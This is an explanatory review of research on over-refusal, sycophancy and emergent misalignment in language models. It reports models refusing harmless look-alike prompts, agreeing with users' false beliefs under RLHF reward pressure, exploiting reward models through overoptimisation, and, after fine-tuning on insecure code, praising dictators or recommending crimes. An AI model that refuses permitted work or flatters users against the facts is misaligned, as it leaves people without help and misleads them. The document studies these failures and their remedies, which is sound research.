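If the spillover depends on similarity, harmless examples should help most when they closely resemble the harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the harmful intent from harmful requests. For example, a training prompt about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a question about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They call the wording that remains a refusal trigger, meaning harmless wording that a model comes to associate with refusal because it appeared in harmful examples. They used GPT-4o to write the harmless versions and kept only those it would answer.

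They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that refused almost nothing to begin with, and tested it on the harmless versions and on rewordings that strayed further and further from them:

| Test prompts | Refused before training | After harmful examples only | With ordinary harmless examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless version | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
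| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loosely related | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained only on harmful examples refused nearly everything, so we can learn little from it about particular triggers. In the last column, however, the refusal rate falls as the prompts become less similar to the harmful originals, which is what the similarity rule predicts.

Xue and colleagues next replaced the ordinary harmless examples, about 22,000 from a general instruction set called Alpaca, with just 248 of their matched ones. Refusals fell from 57% to 21% on a set of everyday user requests, and from nearly 100% to 59% on the hardest OR-Bench prompts. The smaller set worked better because its examples were matched, but refusals remained well above the 5% and 17% measured before any safety training.

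As in the worked example, the model also became less likely to refuse harmful requests. On one test, the share it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% with Alpaca to 8.0% with the matched examples. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, the same share rose from 8% to 25%. With contrast examples built from the more distant rewordings, the model answered fewer harmful requests but refused 55–60% of everyday ones.

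The model trained with Alpaca also refused 96% of school maths problems, compared with 1% for the model trained with matched examples. Similarity of wording cannot explain this difference, because maths problems resemble neither burglary nor the matched examples. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "drop" and "inject" are dangerous in some settings and routine in database queries, but that doesn't explain the maths refusals either. Some other difference between the two training runs probably contributed. The refusal rates are also crude measures, because they come from a search for stock phrases.

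### Why correct labels may not be enough

The simplest fix is to add look-alikes with helpful answers to the training data. Lu and colleagues tried this with the 250 safe prompts from XSTest, and it helped surprisingly little. On OR-Bench, the share of look-alikes that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 53%, but Llama-3-8B stayed at 59% and the smallest model got slightly worse.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, had more success with much less data. They took chat models that already over-refused and fine-tuned them on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 look-alikes with helpful answers. The share of hard OR-Bench prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered rose from 26% to 66%. On CoCoNot, which supplied none of the training prompts, the share rose from 72% to 88%. The share of safe replies to harmful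 prompts stayed at 96% on one test and fell from 99.8% to 97.9% on another.

The proportions may explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues used one look-alike for every two harmful prompts, while Lu and colleagues used one for every four, in a set that was mostly ordinary instructions. The starting models also differed. But Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused a third of the hard look-alikes after training on correctly labelled examples of the same kind.

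Chen and colleagues looked for the reason in the gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which it moves the weights, up to a sign. They computed the gradient for each of 200 examples, found the ten directions that best described the whole set, and measured the share of the gradients' total squared size that lay in those ten. The share was 78% for harmful prompts with refusals, 57% for harmless prompts with the same refusals, and 29% for harmless prompts with helpful answers. Part of the concentration arises because refusals all sound alike, but harmful prompts add to it.

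This matters because gradients that point the same way add up. The sum of 200 gradients of equal length would be 200 times as long as each one if they all pointed in the same direction, but only about 14 times as long if they were all at right angles to each other. Real gradients fall in between, but the effects of training to refuse add up quickly, while the effects of training on the varied look-alikes add up slowly. For example, learning to answer a question about killing time does little to help the model answer one about shooting a film. In the worked example, if each contrast example took only 0.25 off the other look-alikes instead of 0.5, ten contrast examples would leave refusal at 38% instead of 5%.

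The refusals also push directly against the look-alikes' labels. For a given look-alike, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. Let $g_r$ and $g_h$ be the gradients for training the model to refuse it and to answer it, and $\bar g$ the average gradient of the harmful examples. A step on the harmful examples then changes $m$ by about

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_r - g_h)\cdot \bar g.$$

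If $\bar g$ aligns more with refusing the look-alike than with answering it, every batch of harmful examples makes the model more likely to refuse the look-alike, regardless of how the look-alike is labeled. Chen and colleagues derived a condition that guarantees this and found that it held for 70–84% of look-alikes across three models.

The push toward refusal is real but limited. The formula's predicted changes for individual prompts correlated only modestly with the actual changes (0.24 to 0.37). On average, the correctly labelled look-alikes also outweighed the push, so fine-tuning turned Llama-2-7B-Chat's slight preference for refusing them into a slight preference for answering. Chen and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause of over-refusal.

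They also tried weakening the training to refuse by giving the harmful examples half their normal weight. Llama-2-7B-Chat then answered 69% of the hard OR-Bench prompts instead of 66%, but its safe replies on JailbreakBench, a test of harmful requests, fell from 96% to 86%. Weaker correction led to a small gain and a much larger loss, much as in the upper rows of the worked example's table.

### Making the two kinds of prompt less similar

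A developer can also try to lower the similarity. In the worked example, a similarity of 0.2 instead of 0.6 would leave look-alikes at −2 after 20 refusals, so the model would refuse 12% of them. This would require no contrast examples and cause no loss on harmful prompts.

Lu and colleagues attempt this with contrastive refinement, a short stage before the safety training. They use the 250 safe XSTest prompts and 500 harmful ones, without replies. The training changes the activations at a middle layer, which are the numbers the layer produces as it processes a prompt. It moves the activations of prompts of the same kind closer together and those of different kinds further apart, pushing most strongly on the pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay frozen. The stage takes less than a minute, and they then train the model on the usual 20,000 instructions and 1,000 refusals.

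| Model | Training | OR-Bench look-alikes answered | PHTest look-alikes answered | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| | Contrast examples added | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34% | 80% | 95% |
| | Contrast examples added | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 71% | 91% | 94% |
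| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 59% | 85% | 93% |
| | Contrast examples added | 59% | 85% | 91% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 85% | 90% | 91% |

(Two side experiments in the paper list 93% for the smallest model on OR-Bench, but the main results and a recheck with other judges put it at 80–83%.)

The same 250 prompts helped much more in the separate stage than as ordinary training examples. Gradient similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes fell sharply, and during the safety training that followed, the probability of refusal rose only for harmful prompts. This is the best evidence that similarity causes the spillover, because Lu and colleagues changed the similarity without changing the refusals.

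The mathematical argument for why the method works is weaker. The proof that separating activations must lower gradient similarity uses an inner product as an upper bound on the product of two vectors' lengths, but the product of the lengths is the upper bound on the inner product. The measured drop in similarity doesn't depend on this proof.

The stage has side effects. Llama-3-8B's score on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%. The smallest model's replies were noticeably worse after five passes through the contrastive data than after three, so this kind of training can overshoot too.

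Chen and colleagues intervene in the gradients instead. They take the ten directions that dominate the harmful examples, write them as the columns of a matrix $V$, and remove that part from each look-alike's gradient before the weights change:

$$\tilde g = g_h - V V^\top g_h.$$

The harmful and ordinary examples keep their full gradients. Training removes the part of each helpful look-alike's gradient that acts on the refusal directions. For roughly 70–76% of look-alikes, a step along that part raised the probability of a refusal more than that of the helpful answer, even though it could have opposed refusal.

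With this projection alone, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 72% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 66% after plain fine-tuning on the same data. Removing ten random directions lowered the figure to 60%, and removing the ten main directions of ordinary harmless examples lowered it to 51%. The benefit therefore depends on which directions the projection removes. The full method, GOAL, adds a contrastive term like that of Lu and colleagues and reaches 77%.

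### FalseReject and ACTOR

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, tested contrast examples as a remedy on a much larger scale, using about 16,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in 44 categories. One language model wrote the prompts to look as alarming as possible, while another judged whether they were truly harmful. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several other models refused it and a final check found it harmless. Each training reply describes the safe and unsafe ways to read the request, answers the safe one in detail and adds a caution about the other.

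Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. Models trained on the general examples alone were safe but over-refused. With FalseReject added, Llama-3-8B's rate of useful replies rose from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test prompts, but only from 45% to 65% on the hard OR-Bench prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 66% to 99% on the first set and from 53% to 77% on the second. Adding FalseReject examples therefore helps on prompts from other sources, but much of the gain on its own test prompts probably comes from the writing style they share with the training examples.

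Safety did not decline in these runs, and in another experiment it improved. Llama-3-8B trained only on general reasoning examples replied safely to 17% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard test. With FalseReject examples added, it replied safely to all of them, even though every FalseReject prompt is harmless. The worked example showed the opposite effect. Safety probably improved here because the FalseReject replies spell out what would be unsafe, so a single example teaches the model both what is safe and what is not.

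Zhang and colleagues' scoring also favors this kind of reply, because it counts a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that gave every alarming prompt the same hedged answer could score 100% on both kinds without telling them apart.

Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, needed far fewer examples. Their method, ACTOR, repairs a model that already over-refuses by retraining a single layer. They average the layer's activations over 64 harmful prompts, subtract the average over 64 harmless ones, and treat the difference, $R$, as the direction of refusal. For a prompt with activation $a$, the training target is

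$$a - \alpha\,\frac{R\cdot a}{\|R\|^2}\,R$$

if the prompt is harmless, and the same with a plus sign if it is harmful. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The correction is therefore larger for prompts that lie further along the refusal direction. When Dabas and colleagues shifted every prompt by the same amount instead, the model began to produce nonsense.

They trained on harmful prompts, ordinary prompts and 100 look-alikes, 25 from each of four benchmarks, and tested on the remaining prompts and on a fifth benchmark. ACTOR raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average rate of answering look-alikes from 61.5% to 90.7%, while the model's refusals of harmful AdvBench prompts fell from 99.6% to 99.0%. Plain SFT with the same kinds of examples raised the answer rate to 81.3%. ACTOR stayed ahead of SFT even with only 25 look-alikes in total. On Google's Gemma-7B, ACTOR raised the rate only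 from 71.8% to 77.0%, and plain SFT barely raised it.

Chen and colleagues later compared the main methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using similar look-alikes for each:

| Method | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | CoCoNot prompts answered | Safe replies on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26% | 72% | 96% |
| Plain SFT | 66% | 88% | 96% |
| Contrastive refinement | 73% | 86% | 94% |
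| ACTOR | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| GOAL | 77% | 90% | 96% |

Most of the improvement on OR-Bench came from simply including contrast examples, and the more complex methods added 7 to 11 points. On CoCoNot, which none of the methods used for training, plain SFT beat both contrastive refinement and ACTOR.

A reply can avoid refusing and still be useless, so three people rated replies to 200 look-alikes without knowing which method produced them. They judged 66.5% of the replies to be willing, helpful and correct for plain SFT, 70% for ACTOR and 76% for GOAL.

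### Small models and familiar tests

All the models in these experiments have 13 billion weights or fewer, and most date from 2023 or 2024. The training runs were also short. Chen and colleagues' plain fine-tuning took less than ten minutes on one processor. A company's post-training is much longer and has many aims at once. Gradient similarity could change over such a run, even though it stayed stable over a brief one.

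Newer models also have less over-refusal to correct. Before treatment, Qwen3-8B already answered 84% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and 96% of the safe XSTest prompts. Plain SFT raised these rates to 86% and 97%, and GOAL to 86% and 99%.

The tests also overstate how well the remedy works, because the look-alike prompts used in training often come from the same benchmarks. Lu and colleagues took the prompts for their contrastive stage from XSTest and then used it as one of their tests, on which the smallest model's score rose from 73% to 98%. Even separate benchmarks tend to use the same kind of prompt, a harmless request built around a dangerous word.

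Someone also has to decide where the boundary lies in contrast examples. Dabas and colleagues mention a prompt about illicit trading techniques that OR-Bench labels harmless but that others might want a model to refuse. Training on such a prompt moves the model towards the benchmark designers' opinion, which then appears as an improvement on their own test.

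## The view that the reward favours the wrong behaviour

RLHF makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some researchers think fixes go too far because the scores are slightly biased. In their view, the people who compare replies, or the reward model trained on those comparisons, favour agreement or caution a little too often, and training turns this mild preference into a strong tendency.

On this view, the frequency of feedback matters only through its effect on optimisation pressure, meaning how far training pushes the model towards high scores. A developer can raise the pressure by training for more steps or by reducing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. More pressure strengthens whatever behaviour the reward favours, whether or not the developer wanted it.

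### How training magnifies a small preference

The usual RLHF objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without the penalty, a model may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. With the penalty, the best possible policy (the model's probabilities for every reply) has a simple form:

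$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

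Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user the other 80%. Agreeing answers earn 0.5 more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The odds of agreement start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Training multiplies them by $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2 \approx 7.39$, raising them to 1.85, or a 65% chance of agreement.

In the standard model of how people compare replies, a reward difference of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The table shows how much agreement this preference produces at different values of $\beta$:

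| $\beta$ | Agreement if it starts at 20% | Agreement if it starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 75% |

At the lowest $\beta$, a model that agrees 20% of the time at the start ends up agreeing almost every time, even though raters choose the correction in nearly two in five cases. The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion with a fixed reward, so it doesn't include the number of comparisons.

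### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For one such prompt, let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the others. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

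$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model rarely agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge is effectively safe from the amplification, but the last row of the table shows that strong enough pressure can still make rare sycophancy common.

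Under weak pressure, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn more reward on average. Under strong pressure, the few highest-scoring answers matter most. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and under weak pressure ($\beta = 5$) their share rises from 20% to 20.7%. Under strong pressure ($\beta = 1$) their share falls to 4%, because the corrections that score 5 become much more likely. More pressure can therefore reduce sycophancy even when the reward favours agreement on average.

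The reward favours agreement because the raters do. Shapira and colleagues assume that every reply has an underlying value to the raters, and that the probability that raters choose one reply over another depends only on the difference in value. They also assume that the reward model has the same form and is trained on unlimited data. Under these assumptions, the average reward gap between an agreeing answer and a correcting one equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer.

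The reward depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, so it can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth beats it only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. When raters' preferences don't fit the assumed form, the theorem guarantees a reward gap only if their preference for agreement is larger than the reward model's error.

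Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture.

They tested the theory by adding a user's mistaken belief or an "Are you sure?" challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a separate model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

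This confirms that the reward gap predicts the direction of change. It is less certain how common such gaps are, because the two sets of answers came from different instructions, and the reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher for their more encouraging style. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion weights. For most prompts, the reward favoured the correction.

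### Removing the preference from the reward

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. They consider all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does, and choose the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. A developer would obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer to a false-belief prompt:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

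In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which cancels the extra reward exactly and returns agreement to 20%. The method only prevents an increase, so any sycophancy in the starting model remains.

It also depends on knowing which beliefs are false. Suppose a developer applied the same penalty to all agreement, and the model initially agreed 80% of the time on a prompt where the user is right. If the reward were otherwise neutral, the odds of agreement would fall from 4 to 0.54, and the model would agree only 35% of the time. This would be overcorrection, because the penalty is appropriate only when the user is wrong.

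Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It is still unknown whether the smallest sufficient penalty also preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

### Whether raters really prefer agreement

The best-known evidence about raters comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. GPT-4 labelled the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

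Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above sycophantic replies, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because each sycophantic reply was the one that a similar preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

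Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users hoped to hear, and more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N sampling made these repeated mistakes less common, along with wrong answers that matched the user's guess. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

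In October 2026, researchers at Meta revisited the question with a stricter definition. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim doesn't deserve it. They used a language model to grade replies from three datasets of human preferences. The gap below is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

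| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, so raters do not simply like flattery. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies, raters strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral claims, but in Community Alignment, where raters come from five countries, they have a slight preference against it.

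Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are right can still teach it to agree with users in general. In that case, the raters would have made no mistake, and the problem would be too few examples of users who are wrong. This is close to the view that one-sided examples cause the spillover.

A reward model can also be more biased than its raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with people on pairs of replies that differed in a single feature. The models favoured structured replies 89.5% of the time and disagreed with human preferences on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. The paper proposes training the reward model on added contrast examples, in which the reply with the unwanted feature is labelled as worse.

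### Rewards from a written rubric

Developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model that scores replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and the other emphasising its opposite. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric emphasising social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

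They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, separately on each of the 40 rubrics and measured how often it agreed when it shouldn't have. The average gap between the two kinds of rubric grew throughout training:

| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement with the emphasised value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

By the end of training, the gap was positive for all 20 values. The two runs in each pair had the same number of steps, so the amount of feedback can't explain the difference. The rubric's content determined the direction of the difference, and further training increased the effect, as the reward view predicts.

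The effect was small, though. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases under the emphasised values, 36.9% under their opposites and 37.9% under a neutral judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also chosen the values to produce an effect, and 20 values chosen at random shifted agreement in both directions.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Even with unbiased raters, a reward model makes mistakes, and strong optimisation exploits them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large reward model in place of human raters. Its scores, which they called the gold reward, were correct by definition. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

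The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ as constants that depend on the proxy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The formula returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far. If the formula held that far out, the model would have lost all its gains once the KL distance reached about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

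Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the best gold reward available at a given KL distance from the starting model. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run sooner, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Their experiments with the amount of data bear on whether frequent feedback is harmful, because more feedback helped as long as it contained new information. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially.

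*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that, with $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL distance, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. A developer who collects more comparisons can therefore let the model drift further before over-optimisation sets in, but the benefit grows slowly. In the simplest version of the theory, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by only 40%.

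The formula closely fitted their experimental results, even when noise flipped a third of the labels. They tested it by selecting and reweighting replies from a fixed model, and left policy training to future work.

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it skips the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that as such training moves a model away from its starting point, quality rises and then falls along the same curve.

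None of this removes a bias that the raters share. If they consistently prefer agreement, more comparisons only help the reward model learn that preference more accurately.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The most prominent real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

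OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

Some invented numbers show how adding a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores unwarranted agreement 0.4 lower than correction, while user ratings score it 0.6 higher. If user ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the total for agreement minus the total for correction is $-0.4 + w$. With $\beta = 0.25$ and agreement starting at 20%, training on the primary reward alone reduces agreement to 5%, while weighting the two signals equally raises it from 20% to 27%. Agreement increases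 whenever user ratings make up more than 40% of the total reward, even though the primary reward is unchanged.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. These tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were poorly suited to revealing a bias in those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

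The case fits the reward view well, but it can't show that the new signal caused the problem. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that information about the user can increase sycophancy without any change to the reward. When they placed a short profile of the user before each question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Since the models' weights stayed the same, a developer who sees sycophancy rise after an update cannot assume that the reward is responsible.

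### How well the view explains over-refusal

The reward view also explains some early cases of over-refusal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that people often described 2023 models that refused harmless questions as having "too much RLHF". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already reported the problem at Anthropic, where many models gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question.

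The researchers attributed the problem to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and their method of collecting data made this likely. In conversations designed to provoke harmful replies, raters had chosen the more harmful of two replies, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what a good answer looks like. A stock refusal reliably scores well under such a reward.

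*Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that this older data probably taught Anthropic's reward models to favour evasive replies. The harmlessness ratings of a model trained with these reward models fell late in training. The researchers had told raters in this test to prefer a thoughtful reply when both replies were equally harmless, so they suspected that the ratings fell because the model was becoming more evasive. A model trained instead on AI feedback about harmlessness was almost never evasive.

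*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) compares two similar models, only one of which had helpfulness data in its reward. The model without that data performed best around step 250 and then became somewhat evasive. The other model avoided this. Longer training did harm only where the reward had nothing to offset caution, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

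But over-refusal also appears without a reward model. Chen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning experiments in which every label was correct, and the models still refused many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Even if the training targets count as a kind of reward, none favoured refusing a harmless prompt, so the error must have arisen from how training on some prompts affected the models' responses to others.

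The formula for the best policy leaves out how training on one prompt affects replies to others. It sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, using only the rewards for replies to that prompt. If the reward were accurate everywhere, a model that followed the formula exactly would never overcorrect. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so correctly rewarding a refusal on one prompt can make refusals more likely on another. The reward model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so if its training comparisons include many dangerous requests and few harmless ones that sound similar, it may score refusals too highly on the harmless ones, even if the raters judged every pair correctly.

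## The view that a model reads corrections as evidence of its character

Gradient similarity explains how training on one prompt can change the reply to another, but developers usually can't predict which prompts will be similar in this way. Harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes at least share words, but training models to write insecure code has also led them to praise dictators, which has no obvious connection to code. Some researchers, many of them at Anthropic, think the link is character, meaning the sort of assistant that would give the corrected reply.

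*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, states that training even quite narrow behaviour often has "broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. If Claude learned to follow the rule even when it did the person no good, it might come to care more about covering itself than about the person. That trait could then appear far from emotional topics, perhaps as needless disclaimers in answers about tax. Askell and colleagues therefore generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and they try to explain the rules they keep.

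### From a reply to a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain the reasoning in *The Persona Selection Model*. A base model learns to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, so it learns to write as any of them. Later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues predict that training on a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply.

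Many characters could have given the same reply, and training raises the weight of all of them. If $w(c)$ is the weight of character $c$ before the correction, the ordinary rule for updating on evidence gives

$$w'(c) = \frac{w(c)\,p(y \mid x, c)}{\sum_{c'} w(c')\,p(y \mid x, c')}.$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the Assistant could be one of two advisers. The attentive adviser recommends a therapist to people who need one, and the self-protective adviser recommends one to nearly everyone. The attentive adviser starts with a 90% probability. When someone mentions a quarrel with a friend, the attentive adviser recommends a therapist 10% of the time and the self-protective adviser does so 90% of the time. In a real crisis, the figures are 95% and 98%.

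| Corrections | Weight of the self-protective adviser |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 1 referral after a quarrel | 50% |
| 2 referrals after quarrels | 90% |
| 20 referrals in a crisis | 17% |
| 100 referrals in a crisis | 71% |
| 100 referrals in a crisis, 1 quarrel talked through without a referral | 22% |
| 1 referral in a crisis, with a specific reason | 4% |

The last row is based on the assumption that the attentive adviser links 60% of its referrals to something the person said, and the self-protective adviser only 20%. Linking the referral in this way makes the self-protective adviser a less likely source of the reply, so more corrections of this kind would strengthen the attentive adviser.

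Under this formula, two needless referrals do more damage than twenty warranted ones, so the content of the corrections matters more than their number. A hundred warranted referrals still mislead the model, because each is slight evidence that the adviser always refers, but a single contrast example undoes most of the harm. The character view therefore overlaps with the view that one-sided examples cause overcorrection. Real training doesn't compute this formula, and a hundred near-identical examples are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

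Small differences in a target reply could also matter. Marks and colleagues consider a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. The developer could train the model to say that it doesn't know what the prompt contains, or to say that it can't share the contents. Both replies keep the prompt confidential, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the Assistant more willing to lie.

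### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes and extends. Betley's team fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about matters unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, but 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

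When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that secure code didn't produce the misalignment either, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The number of examples and the code itself therefore can't explain the effect. Marks and colleagues describe a similar result when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In their account, writing such code unasked is evidence of malice, while writing it on request shows only that the assistant follows instructions. In their analogy, praising a child for bullying teaches bullying, but praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting.

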